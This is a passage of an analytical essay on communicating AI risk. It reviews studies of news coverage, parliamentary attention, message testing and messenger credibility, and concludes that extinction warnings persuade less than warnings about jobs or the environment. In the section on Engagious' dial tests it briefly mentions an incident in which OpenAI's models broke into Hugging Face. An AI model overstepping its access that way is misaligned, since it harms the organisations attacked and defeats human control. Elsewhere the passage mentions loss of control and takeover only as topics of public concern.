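A person can become more worried about extinction and about losing a job at the same time, because worry has no fixed total. But news space and legislators' time are limited, so any given to an executive's warning is unavailable for other subjects, even if readers and legislators remain as worried about those subjects as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

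To detect crowding out in the news, researchers need to measure both the number of stories about present harms and their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a year, 60 of them about present harms. The next year it runs 200, including 100 about present harms and many about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 60 to 50 percent, but the newspaper has run 40 more stories about them.

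*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, coverage grew so much that almost any subject connected with AI gained space, while the tone became more cautious and even alarmist. This growth shows that extinction and present harms were not competing for a fixed number of AI stories. But ChatGPT drove much of the growth, so it does not show that warnings of extinction brought present harms more coverage.

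Existential risk was also a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 percent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 33 percent covered legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination, 7 percent covered existential risks, and 2 percent covered environmental damage. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the articles, and its categories often differed from those human readers chose. The figures also combine almost three years of news, so a month-by-month count around the statement of May 2023 would better test whether coverage of present harms declined.

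*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. It classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term risks, and the rest as not mainly about risk. Pieces about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased more. No politician wrote about long-term risk. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written one of the pieces, and a colleague classified it. That piece's Swedish title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems.

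American state governments have paid even less attention to loss of control. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the reports of the 18 state AI committees that had published one, most of them written after the 2023 statement. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 61 percent of the reports and misinformation in 44 percent. None mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. But the committees did not cover present harms thoroughly either. They discussed risks briefly and AI's benefits at greater length, and 11 of the 18 aimed to help their state's economy gain from AI.

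National parliaments show a similar preference. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Of the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work, 55 percent were to encourage or invest in the technology and 22 percent were to regulate or restrict it. Attention to AI and work rose over the period but still made up less than 1 percent of speeches in 2026. In both sets of records, hopes for economic growth seem to compete with present harms for attention more than fear of extinction does, though it is reasonable to worry about crowding out when parliaments spend so little time on the subject. Nearly all of this material predates September 2026, when extinction became a much larger subject in Congress.

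The choice of witnesses could also crowd out concern about present harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the senators had not forgotten present harms. But the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped how the senators understood AI and which rules seemed feasible. An executive who testifies takes a seat that could have gone to a tenant or job applicant rejected by an algorithm, whether the executive talks about extinction or economic growth.

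Steady public concern about present harms may not keep Congress's attention on them. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. When the public talked more about AI, members of Congress tended to do so afterwards. But when Schiff separated the messages by subject, this held only for economic questions, not for AI's ethical implications. If Congress still works this way, representatives could neglect biased software even if voters remain as worried about it as Hoes and Gilardi's participants were.

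## Which risk messages raise support for regulation?

Extinction headlines led Hoes and Gilardi's participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but those ratings do not show whether anybody wanted a law as a result. To find out, researchers have to ask about support for policies or willingness to act, such as by signing a petition. The few studies that have done so seem to have conflicting results. In two of them, extinction came last among the risks that campaigners might talk about, while in a third, articles about catastrophic AI raised support for a new federal regulator. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured.

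### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, marking the best and worst of four messages in each, a method called MaxDiff. Every message appeared about 3,500 times.

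Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also did very well. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, which suggests that the subject appeals to people regardless of wording. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". This is slightly overstated, because the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

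Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating rate sounds far-fetched. And they engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. Parents can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but they have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite search data. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

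These reasons are plausible, but the ranking did not test them, and the result for weapons fits them poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and few Americans have experienced an attack with one. Messages about these weapons still beat those about existential risk, and they appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The idea of AI causing mass death by itself may put people off more than the idea of mass death does.

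Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could strongly affect the theme's average. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real", scored so badly that it pulled that theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling. One poorly worded message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

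All four people who wrote the paper work for organisations that want to influence opinion or policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising subjects in an earlier survey, and the paper presents the ranking as validation of that strategy.

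Other communication specialists also recommend talking about harms that people can picture. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to use real examples of AI harming communities, because these help people see AI regulation as a matter of social justice that calls for policy change.

### Why the most appealing message may not persuade the most people

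People often find a message compelling because they already agree with it. If 70 percent of the public supports safety tests for AI, a message about jobs might appeal to most of that group but raise support only to 71 percent. A message about extinction might strike most people as silly but alarm a few who had never considered the danger, raising support to 75 percent. The jobs message would rank as more compelling, even though the extinction message raised support more. The jobs message could just as easily be the one that raises support more, and the ranking wouldn't show which had happened.

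Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people may not predict this accurately about themselves. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, involving more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People told the researchers that a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, as did pictures of floods near their homes, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Responding to an advertisement is very different from supporting a law, but the trial is a good reason not to assume that the messages people say would motivate them actually do.

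Jobs were the winning theme, but Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) used a survey experiment to test how information about the threat to jobs affects support for regulation. Some people read about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, others read about its effect on white-collar work, and a comparison group read a placebo text. The researchers expected news about jobs to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of work was under threat.

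On average, the news had only a modest effect. People who knew more about technology responded strongly and as the researchers had predicted, perhaps because they could more easily see how the news applied to them. So job loss can rank first among messages and still have fairly little effect on the average person's view of regulation.

### Fear, hope and belief in a remedy

An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford measured how articles about AI catastrophe affect policy support. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, three that read an article and one control. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it escaped their control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

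The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9 percent of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But support for having a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, was highest among readers of the hopeful article.

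That second result is less certain than it sounds, because the differences between the three articles were small enough to be chance. All three raised support for the agency above the control group's level by more than chance would explain, so there is stronger evidence that reading about catastrophic AI made people more willing to regulate it, whatever the article's tone. Even the hopeful article included a warning, since it described the same catastrophes before turning to what people could do about them.

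Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work and found the article more credible. People who felt more fear tended to support regulation more. Both patterns fit the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. According to Witte, someone who hears a warning first judges how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If it seems serious, they consider whether the proposed remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they act against the danger. Otherwise, they try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

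If Witte is right, a warning that AI might kill everyone should raise support for regulation more when it is followed by a rule that listeners think would help. The warnings of late 2026 came with specific proposals, so they should have been more effective than the 2023 statement, but only among people who believed that an antitrust waiver or a team of outside evaluators could restrain a superintelligence.

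Research on other subjects partly supports the theory. *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, many of them in studies about health. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average person who got the message ahead of about 61 percent of those who did not. The effect was about twice as large when the message also said that the recommended action would work. But frightening messages without such a statement still had some effect, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired. Offering a remedy therefore seems helpful but not essential. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because people cannot regulate a company themselves in the way they can get a vaccination.

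Evidence from climate research is mixed on how much it matters that a message offers a remedy. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) reports that people who felt fearful were more likely to back climate policies, while people who felt dread were less likely to. Dread may be close to what Witte had in mind, fear without a way out, but the study measured how people already felt, not how a message affected them. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, including some meant to convince them that action works. Approaches that made climate change socially relevant to people were the most effective at getting them to share news articles. On that evidence, a campaigner would need to explain why AI matters to the people the listener knows, as well as what a law could do.

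The most persuasive tone also depends on the regulation proposed. The fearful article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support one. That makes sense, because readers who think researchers are making good progress on safety have less reason to stop their work and more reason to think an agency could supervise it. A group like ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, might therefore need a more fearful message than a group that wants safety tests.

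The student cautioned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment had only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the hopeful article could explain its results. Republicans already saw more risk in AI but were less willing to regulate it, so frightening them further might not win their support.

An earlier study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, showed Americans and Dutch people news items and videos about existential risk from AI. Those with a heightened awareness of the risk widely wanted the government to regulate AI. This agrees with the Oxford result, but it is weaker evidence that the messages changed people's views on policy, because people who are easily alarmed by AI may also be more willing to regulate it for other reasons.

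### The British trial that put the environment first

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 participants to test which of 11 arguments about AI's harms move people from concern to action. According to its summary in ZNetwork, *The data center fight is going global*, AI's effects on the environment were most strongly linked to willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, although they are the harm people most often mention unprompted, and extinction came last.

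*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives more detail. The participants were British adults, and Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026, having registered its plans in advance. The essay reports these scores on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
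| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index scores each harm relative to the best performer, which is set at 100, so extinction's score of 14 is not the percentage of people willing to act. The same scores could describe large effects or tiny ones. Suppose the scores are proportional to the effects. If the environmental text raised willingness to act by 10 points, the extinction text raised it by 1.4. If the environmental text raised it by only 2 points, the two texts would differ by less than 2 points, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

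More than a quarter of the trial's participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. But that figure combines all the arguments, so it doesn't show whether the environmental text won more signatures than the one about extinction. If each person read one argument, there were about 315 people per argument, and the margin of error on the difference in signatures between any two would be about 7 percentage points. The trial could distinguish the arguments at the top of the list from those at the bottom more reliably than it could distinguish arguments ranked next to each other.

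The essay finds the same pattern in activism. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest ever, in London in February 2026. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest, so the comparison is weak evidence of which risk people care about more.

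According to the essay, anger was the only emotion Social Change Lab measured that predicted action. But people who were angry about AI may already have been more politically active, so this doesn't mean campaigners should try to make people angry. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach et al., 2025) also found that outrage helped online petitions spread, but that among petitions that had spread equally far, those expressing more outrage had fewer signatures. Petitions that expressed a sense of agency or of belonging to a group got more. The finding about agency is similar to Witte's point about remedies, since people sign when they think signing can achieve something.

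Social Change Lab sought money for tests of this kind in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on Manifund. It promised strategies that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. The fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, and the ZNetwork article urges climate organisers and funders to join that work. A result that ranks environmental arguments first suits these organisers and funders. Registering the plan in advance limits how far a researcher can steer the analysis, but it doesn't ensure that every argument is worded fairly.

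The American ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme, and the British trial did not test messages about children and AI companions. Messages about jobs came first in one study and well behind in the other, partly because they were compared with different messages. The studies also differed in country, date and measures. The result they share is that extinction came last.

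People who are willing to act on AI may also have quite different rules in mind. In a Gallup poll described in the ZNetwork article, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may want a stricter planning law and have no opinion on who should test the models it runs. The essay expresses hope that victories over local harms will lead to broader safeguards, because audits and incident reports are useful against many dangers, but it calls this the least proven part of the argument.

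### Starting with present harms and building up to catastrophe

Campaigners do not have to choose between present harms and extinction. Engagious, an American firm that tests messages, tried a script that combined them in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting, so researchers can see which sentence wins an audience or loses it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four parts:

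1. Harms that people already know, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Recent incidents, above all the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Particular rules, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

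The second part was not in the original plan. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible.

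Engagious calls the effect "sizable", but its summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants. Between the rounds, the firm also acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. By August the break-in had also been in the news for longer, although few participants knew of it. Any of these changes could have contributed to the effect. The firm also didn't compare its order with others, so we cannot tell from the tests whether starting with jobs works better than starting with Hugging Face.

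A more controlled experiment supports using particular cases. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story made readers more concerned, but those about an identifiable victim did so more than those built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The Hugging Face story has a named victim, though it is a company, and gives people something specific to picture. However, the experiment measured concern, not support for regulation.

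In the July round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, which may be the most useful result for campaigners. The six rules included tests by the Department of Energy, stronger export controls on AI chips and more say for citizens over data centres. If the public at large responds the same way, a campaigner could win approval for a testing law without convincing anyone that AI might end humanity. The script's warnings of catastrophe would then matter mainly for raising the issue's salience or building support for stricter measures such as a pause.

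Both liberals and conservatives had doubts about regulation as a remedy. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and distrusted bureaucracy, but they were more receptive to specific measures than to the general idea of "more regulation." Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or officials to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men thought that American rules would leave China free to continue, and most of that group supported a binding international agreement. If Witte's theory is right, such doubts would weaken a warning's effect, even on people who accept that the danger is real.

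Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation. Participants found much of it weak and did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But a real opponent could drop those promises and argue instead that regulation would help China or burden small companies. A fairer test would let participants hear the opponents' best reply before answering.

### Extinction alone and combined with other harms

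| Study | Participants | Messages | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | Most and least compelling | Jobs first, existential risk last; no measure of change |
| Heinrich and Witko | Survey respondents assigned to job news or a placebo | News of technology's effect on routine or white-collar work | Support for regulating AI | Modest rise on average, strong among people who know technology |
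| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI | Perceived risk, support for an agency and for a pause | Highest risk rating up from 2% to 9% with fear; all three raised support for an agency |
| Social Change Lab trial, in ZNetwork | 3,467 British adults | 11 arguments about different harms | Willingness to act | Environment 100, extinction 14 on a relative index |
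| Engagious | Focus groups of American conservatives and liberals | Script moving from present harms to catastrophe | Reactions on a dial, and discussion | Catastrophe more plausible after the Hugging Face story; no scores |

These results are compatible if talk of extinction persuades some people but is less effective than talk of other harms. The Oxford experiment compared articles about catastrophe with no article and found a rise in support. The British trial and the American ranking compared extinction with other subjects and found it less persuasive. None of the studies found that reading about extinction made people less willing to regulate AI, so the subject itself seems unlikely to cause a backlash, although a distrusted messenger still could.

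The case for combining extinction with present harms is promising but rests mostly on focus groups. To test it, a researcher would randomly assign people to read nothing, a text about present harms, a text about extinction, or a text about both, and then ask everyone about the same named rule. Comparing the combined text with the one on present harms would show whether mentioning extinction adds support or reduces it by making the rest less credible. If support is near 50 percent, the researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group, more than the Oxford experiment had in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups.

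The ranking, the experiments and the dial tests measured only immediate reactions to the messages, so they don't show how long any of these effects last. The Oxford participants who read the fearful or the hopeful article were slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or discuss the subject within six months, but the student did not check whether they did.

If a warning raised support by 5 points and half of the remaining effect faded each week, about 0.3 points would be left after four weeks. Weekly warnings, each as effective as the first, would eventually raise support to about 10 points above its original level just after each warning. People may instead get used to the warnings or become annoyed by them, and nobody has measured which happens with AI.

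Trippenbach and colleagues report that before 2026, about 60 percent of people had remained concerned about losing control of AI, despite years of prominent warnings. The essay on the British trial cites Seismic's survey, which found a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The levels differ, perhaps because the polls asked different questions, but neither result suggests that each new warning increased concern. Without the warnings, however, concern might have fallen further.

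## Does it matter who gives the warning and what they stand to gain?

Most experiments on AI warnings have varied the message but not the speaker. Yet much of the dispute over industry warnings is about whether AI executives gain or lose from them, and both sides assume that listeners care. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly on topics far from AI.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

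In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams studied a speaker with little authority, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement. He was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*. Stricter policing could only hurt him, so listeners couldn't attribute his opinion to self-interest.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published a more detailed experiment in 1978. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes the story they used, about a small town in the American West whose largest employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. In every version, a lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of saving the river. The researchers varied whether he had past ties to industry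 or to environmentalists, and whether he spoke to the company's workers or to a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

The researchers could therefore separate two reasons for doubting a speaker. The first, knowledge bias, is that his background has given him a distorted picture, so he is honest but may be wrong. People saw the lawyer this way when he had a past with environmentalists. The second, reporting bias, is that he is unwilling to say what he knows, in this case because he wants the audience's votes. People suspected this when he was speaking to environmentalists. In both cases, the speech persuaded less than when his past or his audience would have led people to expect him to take the opposite position.

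Wood relates this to two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under discounting, a listener who can explain a statement by the speaker's motives is less inclined to believe it. Under augmentation, a statement seems more likely to be true if the speaker had good reason not to make it, since something must have outweighed that reason.

When listeners think a speaker is self-interested, they mostly suspect reporting bias, meaning that the speaker isn't being frank. They might think, for example, that Amodei warns of catastrophe to help sell shares. Listeners may separately suspect knowledge bias, even in people with nothing to gain. A safety researcher who has spent years among colleagues who talk about extinction may sincerely overestimate the risk of it. By giving up his Anthropic shares, Jacob Coxon answered the suspicion that he was promoting the company for money, but not the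 concern that he was honest but too influenced by the views of a small circle.

The 1978 result also suggests that the same words should be more believable when said to people who dislike hearing them. In September 2026, Altman told his own staff first that OpenAI was open to slowing down, and many of them had money or careers that depended on the company's speed. A reader who knew that might find his statement more believable than a remark on a podcast for people who already fear AI.

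How much a warning persuades depends on what listeners expect from the speaker, and expectations can change. In early 2023 most people probably expected technology executives to praise their products, so the extinction statement was surprising. After three years of such statements, people expect warnings from Amodei, so another should gain less from surprise. By the same reasoning, a warning from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who once compared AI to a microwave oven, might persuade more people than Amodei's next essay would. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter in July 2026, the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained about rivals' talk of doom. That signature was arguably stronger evidence than many of the 533 from Anthropic, although the press paid more attention to the total.

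Wood thought there might be a limit to how far surprise can help. She drew on social judgment theory, according to which people reject a message that is too far from their own opinion. She predicted that listeners would attribute an extreme message to bias even if it went against the speaker's known views. If she was right, someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd would not be persuaded by an executive who stands to lose money by predicting it, and would attribute the warning to something else, such as eccentricity. An executive might do better with such a person by describing what the company's models have already done.

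The older findings are also less consistent than summaries tend to suggest. Wood notes that the predicted effects did not always appear, perhaps because researchers seldom checked what people had expected the speaker to say. One study she cites, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, included a speaker people knew nothing about. A speaker who said the expected thing lacked the advantage of surprise, but was as persuasive as the unknown speaker and only slightly less credible.

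### How far suspicion can reduce belief

The earlier example with Bayes' rule showed that suspicion weakens a warning. We can also use the rule to compare speakers with different motives. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is highly dangerous, and then hears a warning from one of three speakers. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if danger is high | Chance of warning if danger is low | Belief in high danger afterwards |
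|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| An executive who gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| An executive who loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 91% |

For the scientist, the calculation is:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 = 0.77

The result depends on how many times more likely a person is to warn when the danger is high than when it is low. For the scientist, this ratio is eight. For the executive who gains by warning, it is only 1.3, so the warning raises the listener's belief by just 6 points. The executive who loses by warning is less likely than the other two to speak up about a real danger but almost never raises a false alarm, so the ratio is 25 and their warning is the most convincing of the three. Campaigners and critics disagree about whether Amodei gains or loses by his warnings, and the answer could matter a great deal to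 a rational listener.

As in the earlier example, a warning lowers the listener's belief in the danger only if they think a warning is *more* likely when the danger is low. If they put the chance of a warning at 60 percent under high danger and 80 percent under low danger, their belief would drop from 30 to 24 percent. Someone could consistently think that companies with truly dangerous products hide the danger, as cigarette makers did, and that companies with disappointing products talk about catastrophe to seem impressive. But this is a much stronger claim than saying that executives are greedy. If a greedy executive would give the same warning whatever the truth, the warning gives the listener no reason to change their belief.

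Many listeners will be unsure what the executive has to gain. Suppose a listener thinks the executive is equally likely to gain or lose by warning, and uses the table's numbers for each case. After the warning, the listener's belief in high danger rises from 30 to 47 percent. Their belief that the executive gains also rises, from 50 to 80 percent, because an executive who gains is far more likely to give the warning. A warning can therefore make a listener both more worried about the danger and more cynical about the speaker. Dave Karpf's response to Amodei, which combined alarm about the commercial race with deep distrust of Anthropic, need not be contradictory.

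Listeners can also learn from silence, though less from an executive's than from a scientist's. If the scientist in the table says nothing, the listener's belief that the danger is high falls from 30 to 9 percent. It falls only to 18 percent if the executive who would lose by warning says nothing, because that executive would often keep quiet even if the danger were high. Silence from large technology firms should therefore reassure people less than silence from independent researchers.

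Distrust can do more damage to a proposed rule. Suppose the listener has no idea whether a particular testing law would protect the public, and puts the chance at 50 percent. They think an AI executive would endorse such a law 30 percent of the time if it protected the public, and 70 percent of the time if it mainly protected the company. On hearing that the executive supports it, the listener's confidence in the law falls to 30 percent:

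(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30

These numbers are invented too, but the assumption behind them is plausible. Few people think companies are more likely to warn of danger when there is none than when there is, but many think companies prefer rules that favour companies. An executive who gives a warning and proposes a law in the same speech could therefore raise concern about AI while lowering support for that law. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future responded to the September warnings in roughly this way, taking the danger seriously but rejecting the idea that the companies should write the rules. An executive could reduce the problem by backing a rule that plainly hurts their own company more than its rivals, because Kelley's augmentation principle would then apply.

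All of this assumes that listeners reason consistently. In practice, they may dislike Altman so much that anything he fears seems harmless, or they may not notice who gave the warning.

### Experiments that changed the messenger

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effects of a message and its source on 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI could cut energy use in buildings. Another read that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country, with the example that adding it to every Google search would take as much as Ireland uses in a year. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist or scientific study, and half that it came from a news article. A control group read nothing.

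The content mattered much more than the source. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average. The negative text lowered this rating by 28 points when it cited a scientist and by 30 when it cited the news. The positive text raised it by about 20 points with either source. The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although it discussed only electricity.

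The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on the same kind of scale, from a control average of about 42. The source may have mattered here. The increase was 7.6 points when the text was attributed to a scientist, which implies about 3 points when it was attributed to the news. But the positive text lowered support more when it was attributed to the news, so neither source was consistently more persuasive. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points on the difference between the two sources, so Brodeur and colleagues could have missed an effect of the source on views of regulation as large as the effect of the message. Their finding that the source made little difference is much better supported for beliefs about the environment.

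The two sources were also very similar. The news article was reporting research, and neither a scientist nor a journalist stood to gain from what people believed about AI's electricity use, so we can learn little about self-interest from the experiment. An earlier study by Hafner and co-authors, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, went a little further by testing four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. Each recommended energy-efficient heating to households, and again the choice of messenger made no difference, though the content did.

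A survey experiment from July 2021 tested support for regulating large technology firms, rather than AI. The researchers gave 1,200 Americans either no story or a short news story that included a call for tighter rules. The call came from a United Nations expert on privacy, the campaign group Privacy International or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator. The story presented the problem either as a threat to human rights or as a lack of competition. Neither the source nor the argument significantly changed average support for stricter regulation.

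Two features of the experiment may have hidden a difference. About 71 percent of all respondents agreed that the firms needed stricter regulation, which left little room for any story to raise support. Many respondents also forgot the source. Only 68 percent of those who read about the UN expert could name the source afterwards, compared with 62 percent for the FTC and 49 percent for Privacy International. A source's reputation can hardly have much effect on readers who forget the source within minutes. The same problem could arise with AI, since many Americans would not recognise Dario Amodei's name, let alone know that his company was preparing to sell shares.

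The averages also hid political differences. Democrats were most supportive of regulation after reading stories quoting the international bodies, and Republicans after reading those quoting the FTC. Respondents who favoured international cooperation supported regulation more than others did after reading an international source, but not significantly more after reading the FTC story. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because they divide a modest sample into small groups, but they fit the common-sense idea that people listen to institutions they already respect. OpenAI's suggestion of an international body able to slow AI development might therefore win over some Americans and put off others, whatever they think of OpenAI.

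People may also consider whether a speaker is like them. In a 2023 discussion among people worried about AI, one commenter suspected that the public would resist warnings that came mainly from "nerdy white men". The researchers who ran the surveys being discussed replied that women were more supportive than men of both regulation and a pause in AI development. This gives no sign that the speakers' sex has put women off, but it doesn't rule that out, because women might have been even more supportive if more women had been giving the warnings.

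No published experiment seems to have compared people's responses to the same extinction warning when it is attributed to an AI executive and when it is attributed to an independent scientist. The closest evidence is indirect. Naming Bernie Sanders reduced Republican support for a plan to transfer AI companies' stock to the public, which shows that a name can hurt a proposal. Engagious dropped the executives from its script after conservatives found them unconvincing, and the new version was received better, but the firm had also changed other parts of the script.

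Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomised both the content and the source of media messages in a representative American survey, using stories about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. The same method could be used to test industry warnings. One group would read a paragraph about loss of control from the head of an AI company, and another would read the same paragraph from a professor with no ties to the industry. To isolate the effect of self-interest, a researcher would need two more groups to read the executive's version, one with a note that the company is about to sell shares and the other with a note that it has lost investors because of the warning. A comparison group would read nothing.

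The experiment would need 8,000 respondents, with 1,600 in each of these five groups, to detect a 5-point difference fairly reliably. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi surveyed across their three experiments. The researcher should also ask people afterwards who gave the warning and what they thought the speaker wanted. Wood complained that few of the older studies had measured these things. Most importantly, the survey should ask separately about the danger, about a rule with no sponsor, and about the same rule with the speaker's endorsement, because suspicion could affect each differently.

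### What Americans think the companies want

Polls can at least show how much suspicion an AI executive has to overcome. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 71% |
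| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 76% |

Many people in both parties are suspicious of the companies, and many credit them with better motives. Since 78 percent saw a desire for power and 71 percent saw a desire for scientific progress, at least 49 percent saw both. Someone who holds both views might well believe an executive who says the technology is dangerous and still scrutinize what he asks for next.

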